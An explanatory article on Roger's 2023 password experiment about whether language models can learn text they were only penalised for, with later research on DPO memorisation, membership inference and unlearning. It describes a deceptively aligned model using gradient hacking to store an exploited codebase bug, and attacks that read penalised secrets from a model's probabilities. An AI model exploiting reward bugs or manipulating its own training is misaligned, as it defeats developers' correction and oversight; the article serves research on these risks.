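# Language models generating text they were trained only to avoid

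## Training a model against a text, and the worry raised in 2023

In June 2023 Fabien Roger, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked whether a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can become more likely to produce a text it has seen only in training examples that penalise it for that text. *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) reports a small effect. Roger trained a small model, Pythia-160M, only to avoid certain random passwords, and in a different context it then gave the tokens of those passwords a probability 13% above chance. He designed the setting to bring the effect out, and the effect disappeared when he removed artificial conditions such as freezing half of the network's weights for part of the training.

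### How training lowers the probability of a text

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Large Language Models* illustrates this with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Because the probabilities must add up to one, lowering the probability of one token raises the probability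 of others.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. This product quickly becomes tiny as the text gets longer, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, often averaged per token. A model that assigns equal probability to 26 possible next tokens gives each of them 1/26, a log-likelihood of −3.26. If a model assigned a probability of 1 to every token in the text, the log-likelihood would be 0, the highest possible value.

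Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the log-likelihood of a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Plain fine-tuning keeps the same objective, so it only raises the likelihood of the texts in its data. Preference training, usually the last stage, introduces penalties for responses in the data that the developers do not want.

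Reinforcement learning is one way to apply a penalty. The model writes a response, a separate model or an automatic check scores it, and the training algorithm changes the weights accordingly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the common core of these algorithms as

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the output $a$ after the text $s$. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make $a$ more likely, and $\Psi$ is a score for how good $a$ was. Training makes $a$ more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In practice $\Psi$ is usually an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. A text then becomes less likely when its reward is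 below the baseline.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives how a reward of −1 changes the logits at a single position. If the model gave the sampled token probability *p*, that token's logit falls in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), and the logit of every other token rises in proportion to *p* times its own probability. The tokens the model already rated as likely therefore gain the most. The changes also get smaller as *p* shrinks, and the penalties stop once the model no longer produces the text, because a text can be penalised only after the model writes it.

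Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does without the sampling and the separate scoring. It takes ready-made pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to minimise a loss, which Lambert sets out in full and which shortens to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)\big], \quad \text{where } \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

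The prompt is $x$, the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training. $\Delta(y)$ compares the two models on one response. It is zero at the start, positive for a response that has since become more likely and negative for one that has become less likely. The loss depends only on the gap $\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)$. The factor $\beta$ scales this gap and so determines how far the model has to move from the reference to lower the loss. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the scaled gap to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when the gap is negative and nearly zero when it is strongly positive. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs.

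At the start the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ = 0.1, the value Roger used, and the log-likelihood of the rejected response, summed over its tokens, falls by 30 while that of the chosen response stays the same. The rejected response is then about ten trillion times less likely and the loss is 0.05, but training still pushes that response down further, with about a tenth of the initial force. Lambert notes that the loss can fall even when both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes this to DPO constraining relative preference but not absolute likelihood.

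For penalised text, the practical difference between the methods is that DPO can keep penalising a text that the model would never write. Roger chose DPO for speed, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would need far longer to make a model memorise anything from penalties. He expected long RLHF runs to give the same result because both methods optimise the same objective, which is reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. That may not follow, because two methods can share an optimum and still differ in how close they get to it. The analysis by Zhu and colleagues suggests that in reinforcement learning on a model's own output, penalties would become scarce well before the text became as improbable as DPO can make it.

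### The bug in the codebase

Roger's worry starts from adversarial training, in which developers look for a model's worst failures and train against them. Suppose a powerful model comes across a strange bug in the developers' codebase during training and exploits it to get a higher reward. The developers do not know how to fix the bug, but they can train the model on the episode with the minimum reward so that it will not exploit the bug again.

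The model might learn a general disposition not to exploit bugs, which is presumably what the developers want. It might also memorise this particular bug and avoid it. A reward is one number for a whole episode and does not indicate which feature of the episode earned it, so the developers may be unable to prevent the memorising. Roger calls what a model learns in this way negative knowledge.

The mathematics lends the idea some support. Lambert derives the optimal solution to the objective behind RLHF and DPO, in which each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the reference model gives two responses similar probabilities but only one earned the minimum reward, the optimal model gives them very different probabilities, which is possible only if something in its weights distinguishes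 them. A general rule is enough when the penalised response belongs to a recognisable class, such as code that exploits bugs, but the model has to memorise the response if it is an arbitrary string.

A user with access to the logits could recover the memory by looking for abnormally low values and reading the secret from them. This is the simplest route, and it requires no misbehaviour by the model.

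If a model chooses among 26 equally likely tokens, each has probability 0.0385. If training then penalises one token until its probability is 0.0001, the other 25 share the remaining 0.9999 equally, by symmetry, and rise to about 0.04 each. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, what a penalty takes from one of them goes mainly to the others in that group. In the example, the penalised token is now 400 times less likely than any other, so anyone who sees the probabilities can identify it, which was impossible before the penalty. Someone who could only sample from the model would also notice after a while, because in 200 draws each ordinary token appears about eight times and the penalised one most likely never appears.

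In real text, nearly all of a large vocabulary is already very improbable at any point in a sentence, so a low probability does not stand out by itself. An attacker would need some idea of what the probability should have been, for instance from a copy of the model made before the penalty. The penalty also need not lower the probability of every token in a long text. It applies to the text as a whole, and a model can make a sentence all but impossible by suppressing a single word.

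In the remaining routes, the model itself writes the text it was penalised for, in response to a prompt different from the one that accompanied the penalty. *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, the blog post in which Roger presented the same work, describes a case where somebody asks a model for buggy code, or the model prompts itself to write such code during a longer task. The model could then use the bugs it had learned to avoid. The post also considers a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Such a model might practise gradient hacking, acting during training to influence how the training changes its weights, and use the penalised example to store the bug.

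Roger went on to test a more mundane route. Penalised text sometimes contains useful information, such as a correct function that appears nowhere else in the training data. If another part of the training rewards the model for writing correct functions, it also rewards the model for using what it remembers from penalised examples. This is mostly fine where the developers intend it, but the model may generalise and start using other penalised text that they never wanted it to reproduce.

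Roger himself called the worry "quite speculative" and asked whether it could arise through ordinary training or would mostly arise once models can do gradient hacking.

### A memory with a sign

Generating a memorised text requires much more of a model than giving it a low logit that a user can read. Roger drew a small circuit to show how a model could use the same memory both to avoid the text and to generate it. One part of the network recognises the beginning of a memorised text and signals the next token. Another part reads the context and supplies a sign, −1 in contexts like those where the model was penalised and +1 in others. The network multiplies the two, and the product lowers or raises the memorised token's logit.

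In the 26-token example, suppose all the logits start at 0 and the memory has a strength of 6. The memorised token then gets a logit of −6 and a probability of 0.0001 if the sign is −1, or a logit of 6 and a probability of 0.94 if the sign is +1. Changing the sign, without adding any information about the token, is enough to take the model from almost never producing it to almost always producing it.

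This circuit is an illustration, and Roger did not find it in a model. In the comments under the post, he wrote that the multiplying node probably does not exist in that form in the real network. He added that the circuit generalises perfectly, to everything the network has memorised, which his trained models clearly did not. Whether another context can recover a memory also depends on where the network stores it. According to Roger, none can if the memory is stored in the final layer, which converts the internal state into logits.

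### Learning from a penalty and hiding behind one

Roger claims that penalising a text can teach a model that text. A more familiar claim is that penalising something the model already knows may suppress it without removing it, so that the output becomes less likely but the information stays in the weights. Both claims cast doubt on penalties as a way to make a model safe, which is perhaps why people confuse them, but either could be true without the other.

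Jailbreaks show the difference. These are prompts that get a chatbot to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, such as help with illegal activities. Roger points out that pretrained models could usually write such material before anyone trained them to be harmless, so a successful jailbreak probably gets around the later training rather than drawing on anything the penalties taught. He also denied that his work supports the "Waluigi effect", the hypothesis that language models are more likely to break rules they have learned to follow, since that hypothesis concerns behaviour from pretraining. The codebase scenario is less clear. The model found the bug itself, so in some sense it could already produce it, but it did so only by luck, and the penalty might make it remember the bug.

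There is some evidence that penalties can change little of what a model already knows. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, only by penalising its own wrong answers. Its first-attempt success rate on the MATH test rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts stayed at 96.9%. They conclude that the penalties shifted probability towards plausible answers the model could already produce and left its basic knowledge intact. They did not check whether the penalised answers could still be recovered, so the result makes it plausible, but does not show, that penalties hide those answers rather than remove them.

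To show that a penalty taught a model a text, an experimenter needs a text that the model could not have known or guessed beforehand, which is why Roger used random passwords. To show that a penalty hid knowledge, the experimenter needs knowledge that the model demonstrably had and some way of bringing it back. Most work on hidden knowledge concerns unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose specified knowledge. The two problems also need different remedies. Roger advised AI companies to limit the sensitive information in their training data, even when it always receives the minimum reward, or to demonstrate that his effect is very unlikely to apply to them. But removing a secret from the penalised examples does not help if the model already learned it in pretraining.

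## The password experiment of June 2023

Roger chose a task that a model can learn only by memorising. Each password is a string of 16 tokens drawn at random from a set of 26, which allows about $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ different passwords. A model that has never been trained on a particular password can do no better than give each of its tokens a probability of 1/26. If a model reliably does better on a password that appeared only in penalised examples, it must have learned something about the password from them.

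### The passwords and the two prefixes

Every password follows one of two prefixes, "regular" or "reverse". Random passwords appear after "regular" as correct output, and none appears twice, so the model has little chance to memorise them. Another 2,560 passwords appear 60 times each, and training always penalises them after "regular". In a later phase, Roger trains the model to write 2,432 of these, the useful-negative passwords, after "reverse". The other 128, or 5%, are the held-out-negative passwords, which never follow "reverse" during training.

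By the end, the training had therefore taught the model both to avoid penalised passwords and to write 95% of them in a context marked for the purpose. Only the 128 held-out-negative passwords fit the description in the paper's title. The experiment tests whether a habit the model learned on the other 2,432 extends to these 128.

The model, Pythia-160M, belongs to a family that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues introduced in *Pythia* (2023) for research on how language models develop. The family has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same public text in the same order. Pythia-160M, the second smallest, has 12 layers. One run of the experiment took about 20 minutes on one A100, a data-centre chip, and all of Roger's runs took roughly 30 hours in total.

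### Three phases of training

Phase 1 is plain fine-tuning on 8,192 random passwords, each preceded by "regular". The model learns the format, which 26 tokens can occur and that they are equally likely. It reaches the best score possible without memorising any passwords. A frozen copy of this model is then the reference for DPO. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues recommend much the same preparation when no suitable reference model exists, making one by training on the preferred responses.

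In phase 2 the model trains on DPO alone, with $\beta$ = 0.1. Each pair has a random password as the preferred response and a penalised password as the rejected one, both after "regular". Since both are random strings, no general rule separates them. Only the penalised passwords recur, so the model can lower its loss only by memorising which passwords to avoid. If a penalty ever creates negative knowledge, it should do so here. Roger also froze half of the network during this phase, for reasons given below.

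Phase 3 combines three objectives. DPO continues with a weight of 1 in the total loss, and fine-tuning on random passwords after "regular" resumes with a weight of 0.2. Phase 3 also adds fine-tuning on the useful-negative passwords after "reverse", with a weight of 0.2.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passwords | Correct output after "regular" | Preferred in DPO pairs after "regular" | Correct output and preferred in DPO pairs, after "regular" |
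| Useful-negative passwords | Absent | Penalised after "regular" | Penalised after "regular", correct output after "reverse" |
| Held-out-negative passwords | Absent | Penalised after "regular" | Penalised after "regular" |

During phase 2 the model never sees "reverse", so it isn't taught to limit its avoidance to "regular". Phase 3 does teach this, but only with useful-negative passwords as examples. From these the model could learn to write any password it has learned to avoid when it sees "reverse", or it could learn to write only those 2,432 passwords. According to *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, phase 3 determines which of the two it learns.

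### The metric and its control

Roger measured how likely the held-out-negative passwords become after "reverse". Written out token by token, the metric is

$$\max_t S_t, \quad \text{where } S_t = \frac{1}{128} \sum_{x \in H} \frac{1}{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} \log P_t(x_i \mid \text{reverse}, x_{<i})$$

Here $H$ is the set of 128 held-out-negative passwords, $x_i$ is token number $i$ of password $x$, and $x_{<i}$ is the tokens before it. $P_t$ is the probability the model assigns at moment $t$ of phase 3. $S_t$ is the average log-likelihood over 2,048 tokens at that moment, and the metric is the highest value it reaches. The model receives the correct preceding tokens before each prediction, so the metric measures how well it continues a password, which is easier than producing one from the prefix alone.

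The baseline is log(1/26), or −3.26, the score of a model that has memorised nothing and spreads its probability evenly. A score above it means that at some point in phase 3 the model gave the held-out-negative passwords a higher probability than chance.

The formula takes the highest point of the curve, so even if the model had learned nothing and its score only fluctuated around −3.26, the result would usually be slightly above the baseline. Roger checked for this bias by computing the same metric for random passwords. Their best score was slightly below −3.26, so picking the best moment probably does not explain the result. This control would be less convincing if the scores of penalised passwords fluctuated more than those of random ones, which they might, since phases 2 and 3 affect them more strongly. But the curves of the individual runs also show the held-out-negative passwords rising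 above the baseline for a distinct stretch of phase 3, which does not look like noise.

### What an increase of 13% amounts to

Over eight runs, the held-out-negative passwords were on average 13% more likely than the baseline. Roger reports a p-value below 0.0003 from a t-test. Each run used a different random seed, which determined the passwords, so the effect does not depend on one particular set of passwords.

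The 13% increase is per token and is based on a geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging logarithms and converting back. The typical probability of the correct next token rises from 0.0385 to about 0.0435, and the average log-likelihood rises from −3.26 to about −3.14. Given "reverse" and the first 15 tokens of a held-out-negative password, the model would predict the last token correctly about once more in every 200 attempts than random guessing would.

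For a whole password the increase compounds over 16 tokens, and 1.13 to the power of 16 is about 7. The typical password therefore becomes seven times more likely, but its probability only rises from roughly $2.3 \times 10^{-23}$ to $1.6 \times 10^{-22}$. The model would need about $6 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce a given password once. Roger found a shift in probabilities, but the model did not recite a password. The post's summary that the model can "guess passwords 13% more often" than by guessing randomly is misleading if read as referring to complete passwords, because the 13% applies to each token.

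If the model had learned the broad lesson perfectly, it would write each of the 2,560 penalised passwords equally often after "reverse". It still could not identify the target password until it had seen the first few tokens, so each password would have a probability of 1/2,560, or a log-likelihood of −0.49 per token. The observed effect covers about 4% of the distance from −3.26 to −0.49.

The model may not have memorised complete passwords in phase 2, since suppressing a few tokens is enough to make a whole password very unlikely. Changing the prefix could not recover tokens that the model never memorised.

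The average also doesn't show how the increase is distributed. It would be the same whether every token became slightly more likely or a single token in each password rose from 0.0385 to 0.27 while the other 15 stayed at chance. This difference matters for secrets because in the second case the model would have revealed one specific piece of each password. The average could also combine a few passwords that the model remembered well with many that it did not remember at all.

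An attacker who could see the model's probabilities would do better to look for abnormally low values after "regular" than for a slightly higher value after "reverse", where one token had a probability of 0.0435 and others had about 0.038.

### The conditions for the effect

The effect depends on the prefixes. When Roger ran a version without them, the held-out-negative passwords did not rise above the baseline. This is expected, because without prefixes, training pushes the model both to write and to avoid the useful-negative passwords in the same context, with no cue for which to do. The held-out-negative passwords are also measured in the same context where they are penalised.

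Decision Transformers use prefixes in a similar way. They learn by next-token prediction from sequences labelled with a desired reward. Their training includes bad sequences and makes them more likely after a low-reward label. Roger points out that it would not be surprising if such text leaked into other contexts, since a model too weak to attend properly to the label could mix the contexts up. In his experiment, training never directly raises the probability of the held-out-negative passwords. He expected them to leak only from a model capable enough to work out what the prefix does and apply it to everything it had learned to avoid.

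If that is right, larger models deserve particular attention. Roger tried several sizes of Pythia and later added results for the 1.4-billion and 2.8-billion-parameter versions to the post. The effect appeared in only some of the models, even though the whole family learned from the same text in the same order. We therefore can't assume that the Pythia-160M result holds for its close relatives, much less for commercial systems many times larger. The comparisons between models also used only five seeds each, while the headline result used eight.

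Freezing half of the network is the most artificial of the conditions, and the paper is inconsistent about which half is frozen. It is the second half according to the description of phase 2 and the caption of the figure that compares runs with and without freezing. But in the main text of the results, Roger writes that freezing the first half is required, and the same slip appears in the post.

Roger's reasoning, that no other context can recover a memory stored in the final layer (the unembedding), fits freezing the second half of the model. The model then has to store what it learns about the passwords in the first half, and once the later layers can change again in phase 3, they can learn to respond to it differently depending on the prefix. Freezing the first half would instead force the memories into the layers from which Roger thought they would be hardest to recover. In Pythia-160M,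 half the model would be six of the 12 layers. The unembedding has separate weights from those that read the input tokens, so one can be frozen without the other.

The effect did not appear in Roger's models unless half the network was frozen during training. No developer would do this in preference training merely to make penalised text easier to recover, so for ordinary training of small models, the experiment is as much evidence against the effect as for it. Roger expected freezing to matter less in much larger networks, but he did not test that.

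The effect also appeared only when held-out-negative passwords made up less than 25% of the penalised passwords, with the model learning to write the rest. Arithmetic may explain part of this. In phase 3, a model that spreads its probability over all the penalised passwords gives some of it to the held-out-negative ones, which lowers the log-likelihood of the useful-negative ones. If held-out-negative passwords are 5% of the total, the reduction is only 0.05 per useful-negative password, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct this. At 25% the reduction is 0.29, nearly six times as much, so the model gains more from telling the two groups apart.

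This condition is also where the experiment differs most from the codebase scenario. A developer who penalises a model for exploiting a bug does not normally then reward it for writing most of the other things it was penalised for. Something closer to Roger's mixture could arise if useful code that the model needed elsewhere made up a large part of the penalised examples.

Finally, the effect is temporary. The held-out-negative passwords rise above the baseline for part of phase 3 and then fall back. As the model becomes more confident about the useful-negative passwords after "reverse", less probability is left for anything else. The model seems to learn a weak form of the broad lesson before it learns the narrow one. Because the metric records the peak, it shows whether the effect can happen at all, but a model trained to the end of phase 3 would not show the effect. Roger found even the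 slight spread to the held-out-negative passwords "weird" and had no firm explanation for it.

### Advice to AI companies and further work

In his post, Roger gave AI companies two options: limit the sensitive information in their training data, or show that the effect is very unlikely to apply to them. How hard the first option is depends on the secret. If a leaked password appears in a penalised conversation, a developer can replace it with a dummy string and the model still learns what was wrong with the conversation. A bug that the model exploited is harder to remove, because the model is being penalised for exploiting it. For the second option, a company could adapt the experiment by planting random strings in the penalised examples of a real training run, then checking whether the model gives them more probability in other contexts than strings it has never seen.

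The evidence for the advice is thin, and Roger is not entirely consistent about what it shows. He concludes that the experiment demonstrates that the phenomenon could occur in practice, but elsewhere in the post he calls it a "worst-case toy setting" and disclaims any prediction about practice. The more modest description fits the results better. They refute the assumption that a model can never become more likely to write a text it was only penalised for, but they give no estimate of how often this happens in ordinary training. The advice does not need such an estimate when a secret is easy to remove, but giving up useful training examples would require stronger evidence.

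Roger wanted to see training setups that produce a larger effect and in which the model keeps using negative knowledge instead of doing so only temporarily. He also asked for demonstrations on realistic tasks and for interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings, to find out how and when the effect arises. In the post's comments, he advised anyone attempting the interpretability work to use passwords of only one or two tokens and a much larger set of possible tokens, since the memory of a 16-token string is probably very hard to trace inside a network. He was not sure the effect would still occur with these changes.

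## Explanations and later tests of what penalised text leaves behind, 2023 to 2026

The held-out-negative passwords rose slightly after "reverse", although nothing in Roger's training directly rewarded them. The link between them and the useful-negative passwords must come from the training the two groups shared, in which the model learned to avoid both. Resemblance cannot explain the rise, because the passwords' tokens are random. A held-out-negative password is on average no more like the useful-negative ones than any other random string is, and random passwords did not rise above chance.

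### What the penalties may have taught the model

One reader, commenting under *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, suggested that the model learns not only to avoid each password but also to group them as "the things to avoid saying", and that later training could then act on the whole group at once. If so, when the model learns to write the useful-negative passwords, the probability of passwords penalised separately, say after a third prefix, should rise less than that of passwords in the same group.

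Another reader saw a parallel with *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, in which researchers train a model on a set of documents and on further texts that require knowledge from some of them. The model then starts using the other documents too. Roger agreed that his experiment relies on the same kind of technique, and thought the paper had probably influenced his design. On this account, the model learns from 2,432 examples that its memories of passwords are useful after "reverse" and applies this to the remaining 128, so the penalty itself hardly matters. The effect should then be at least as large if the model first memorises all the passwords as correct output.

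Roger's guess was "leakage". The difference between the two prefixes gives the network a direction in its internal state that could act as the sign in his circuit. He thought training would naturally connect this direction to the useful-negative passwords, and wondered whether the connection spilled over into neighbouring dimensions. If so, a held-out-negative password should become more likely only if the network happens to store it close to useful-negative ones. Leakage would also explain why the effect faded as the model became more precise. Roger suspected that the passwords might have to be long, because memorising something complex could force the network to store both groups in a similar way.

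If the effect comes from forming a category or learning a general lesson, it should grow with model size, because more capable models tend to do both better. If it comes from leakage, it should shrink, because a larger network has more room to store memories separately.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, a post from December 2025, describes the experiment in terms of personas, which are bundles of correlated tendencies where reinforcing some brings out the rest. The post's other examples include emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. On this reading, DPO created a persona that writes the penalised passwords, and phase 3 elicited it by training the model to write some of them. The post describes the outcome as generalising to the other passwords, which overstates a temporary 13% increase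 per token. Its remark that introducing a persona robustly seems rather difficult fits Roger's result better.

A persona whose only trait is writing certain random strings is hard to distinguish from a category. The two readings would make different predictions about richer material, such as dishonest behaviour. If developers penalise a model for many kinds of dishonesty and later reward a few of them by mistake, the persona reading predicts that other kinds will appear too, including some that were never in the training data.

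A comment from November 2025 under *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* cites the experiment for a weaker claim, that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has circuitry it can reuse. If so, a model should need less training to write a password that it has previously learned to avoid. Roger did not report such a comparison, though it would be easy to make. A positive result would matter even if the held-out-negative passwords never became more likely, because it would mean that penalising text makes it easier to teach later.

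A search of arXiv up to December 2026 found no test of these explanations on the password experiment, and no replication of that experiment on models larger than Roger's.

### Similar effects that do not depend on penalties

Roger distinguished his effect from jailbreaks and the Waluigi effect because those two involve things a model learned in pretraining. He made the same distinction when a commenter asked about a theoretical paper on getting aligned models to misbehave. As Roger summarised it, the paper assumes a model that is 99% likely to be friendly and 1% likely to be malicious, and shows that a long enough prompt can bring out the malicious side. Such a model can already say bad things but gives them a low probability. Roger therefore thought the paper was relevant to jailbreaks but not to his question.

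Warnings in ordinary training data can teach a model to produce the text they accompany, as the low-reward labels of Decision Transformers can. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on insecure code labelled "do not use". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, compared with 83.3% after training on the code without warnings and 16.7% with no fine-tuning. The training rewarded the model for predicting the code that followed the warning and included no penalty, and the model also reproduced the warning every time. The study is small, and there may have been only about 30 outputs per condition, since all its rates are multiples of one thirtieth.

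### Memorisation in reinforcement learning and direct preference training

Roger expected long RLHF runs to give the same result as DPO. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that methods with supposedly equivalent objectives can differ greatly in how much a model memorises. They used 3,562 synthetic Python programs and took a line from each as the target. They counted a target as memorised if the model, given the surrounding code, reproduced it almost exactly, but a control model that had not trained on the program did not.

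| Use of the programs in training | Model | Targets memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8B) | 17.6% |
| Training the reward model in RLHF | Gemini Nano-1 (1.8B) | 0.9% |
| Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) | Gemma 2B | 18.2% |
| Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) | Gemma 7B | 19.5% |

IPO, a close relative of DPO, also trains the language model directly on the preference data. In RLHF, that data trains a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning stage then uses the prompts without the targets, and the reward model scores whatever the language model writes. The language model can therefore learn a target only if it happens to write something close to it.

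The comparison is not exact, because the RLHF and IPO results come from different base models. The gap nearly disappeared on a second dataset, whose targets were invented file paths containing people's names. After plain fine-tuning, the model reproduced these paths in 50% of its completions, compared with 0.6% after IPO and none after RLHF. A model can therefore memorise a lot or very little from direct preference training, depending on the data.

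When Pappu and colleagues also weakened the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the model degenerated into writing only "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. This was probably because comments made up almost half of the lines that the reward model had learned to score highly. Using a reward model trained only on the file paths avoided this problem, but there was still no demonstrable memorisation, so weakening the penalty was not enough to make reinforcement learning behave like direct training.

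However, all these figures are for preferred text. Pappu and colleagues labelled all 3,562 programs as good because they expected this to make memorisation more likely. The file-path dataset included 1,503 examples labelled as bad, but they measured only whether the model reproduced the paths from the good ones.

Reinforcement learning would plausibly teach a model even less about penalised text that somebody else wrote, such as a leaked password in a user's conversation, because the model would have to write the password itself before it could be penalised for it. The argument is weaker for the bug in the codebase, because the model has already written the exploit and the penalty acts on that text directly, as it does in DPO.

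### Detecting a rejected response

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, measured the traces that rejected responses leave in a trained model. They studied membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Their attack divides the trained model's probability for a response by a reference model's. An unusually low ratio suggests that the response was in the data as a rejected one. This is the search for abnormally low probabilities that Roger described, applied to whole responses.

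The attack's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside that data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. On answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, the attack scored between 0.68 and 0.79 for rejected responses in eight models trained with DPO. It scored between 0.51 and 0.55 when the same models were trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO left a detectable trace of the rejected text but PPO left almost none, which is further evidence against Roger's expectation.

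Part of the trace attributed to DPO may have another cause. For one model, Mistral-7B, the attack scored 0.61 on rejected responses after supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.76 after DPO.

The trace was also weaker where a general rule was enough to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. In a second task, the models learned to write positive film reviews, and the larger models' scores for rejected responses were only about 0.6. Mistral-7B could distinguish preferred from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of its first pass through the data, so the task required little memorisation of individual reviews. Random passwords have to be memorised because no general rule separates the preferred ones from the rejected ones.

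Detecting a text is much easier than producing it. The attacker supplies the text and needs only a yes or no from the model, which is one bit of information. Producing one of Roger's passwords takes about 75 bits, or 4.7 for each of its 16 tokens. A detector can also add up tiny reductions in probability over hundreds of tokens, even if none is large enough to reveal a token by itself.

An attacker could try to use detection to extract a secret by testing every possible one. With 10,000 possible codes and an AUROC of 0.76, about 2,400 wrong codes would on average look more suspicious than the right one. Searching one token at a time would take far fewer tests, at most 416 for one of Roger's passwords, but it would work only if the penalty had clearly lowered the probability of every token. Feng and colleagues scored whole responses, so their results do not show whether this happened.

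### The squeezing effect

Penalising a text also changes the probabilities of other texts. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes a "squeezing effect", in which penalising an output that is already unlikely moves probability to the model's favourite output and away from most others. In a simple model of one training step, the logit of the penalised token falls in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own token's probability. With four tokens and a large step, this gives:

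| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| D (penalised) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

A gains ten percentage points, almost entirely from B and C, because D had only one to lose. B and C become less likely even though their logits rise, because A's logit rises more. The rule that Zhu and colleagues derived for reinforcement learning includes an extra factor, the probability of the penalised token, which would make the push on D a hundred times weaker. Squeezing is therefore a particular problem for DPO on ready-made responses, which may be very unlikely under the model from the start.

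*Gradient-Gated DPO* measured the effect in Pythia-410M. DPO lowered the log-likelihood of rejected responses by 26.4 and that of preferred responses by 11.9, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. A typical preferred response became nearly 150,000 times less likely, although DPO is meant to make such responses more likely. The paper proposes weakening the penalty once a rejected response has become very improbable. With this change, the log-likelihood of preferred responses rose slightly. A weaker penalty might also leave less evidence for membership inference to detect, but the paper does not test this.

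Squeezing does not explain Roger's result. It makes the most likely output even more likely, not the penalised text, and Roger's model began DPO with 26 equally likely tokens, so no single token was most likely. When a penalty spreads to similar text, it tends to lower the probability of that text too. In the experiments behind Ren's analysis, rephrased versions of a rejected response also became less likely, though more slowly than the response itself. Phase 3 of Roger's experiment had to reverse this avoidance.

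### The role of penalties over a whole training run

Ren's rule describes a single training step, but the effect of penalties can change as training continues. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect over whole training runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They took the fully trained model's answers and calculated whether, at earlier points in training, the penalties were pushing the model towards or away from those answers. They did the same for the part of the training that makes preferred text more likely.

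In DPO, the penalties did not clearly push the model towards its final answers on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from a different dataset, they pushed it away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. In PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning algorithms, the penalties pushed it away from its final answers throughout training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this keeps the model exploring alternatives.

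Penalties in DPO can therefore help shape how a model responds to unfamiliar prompts, and they play a different role in reinforcement learning. This is another reason not to assume that a long RLHF run would reproduce Roger's result. But the final answers in these tests were ordinary responses to requests for help. In a realistic training run, Roger's effect would show up as penalised responses becoming more likely on unfamiliar prompts, and Wang and colleagues did not check for this.

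## Whether unlearning and safety fine-tuning remove knowledge, 2024 to 2026

Roger's passwords were new to the model when the penalties began. Unlearning applies similar penalties to text that a model already knows, usually from pretraining. The question is whether this removes the knowledge from the weights or only makes it harder to extract.

### Penalties as a method of unlearning

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses the pretraining objective to make a text less likely. The updates do not shrink once the text is very improbable, so the weights keep changing and the model's other abilities deteriorate. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this "catastrophic collapse". In the paper's tests, the model's general performance soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish.

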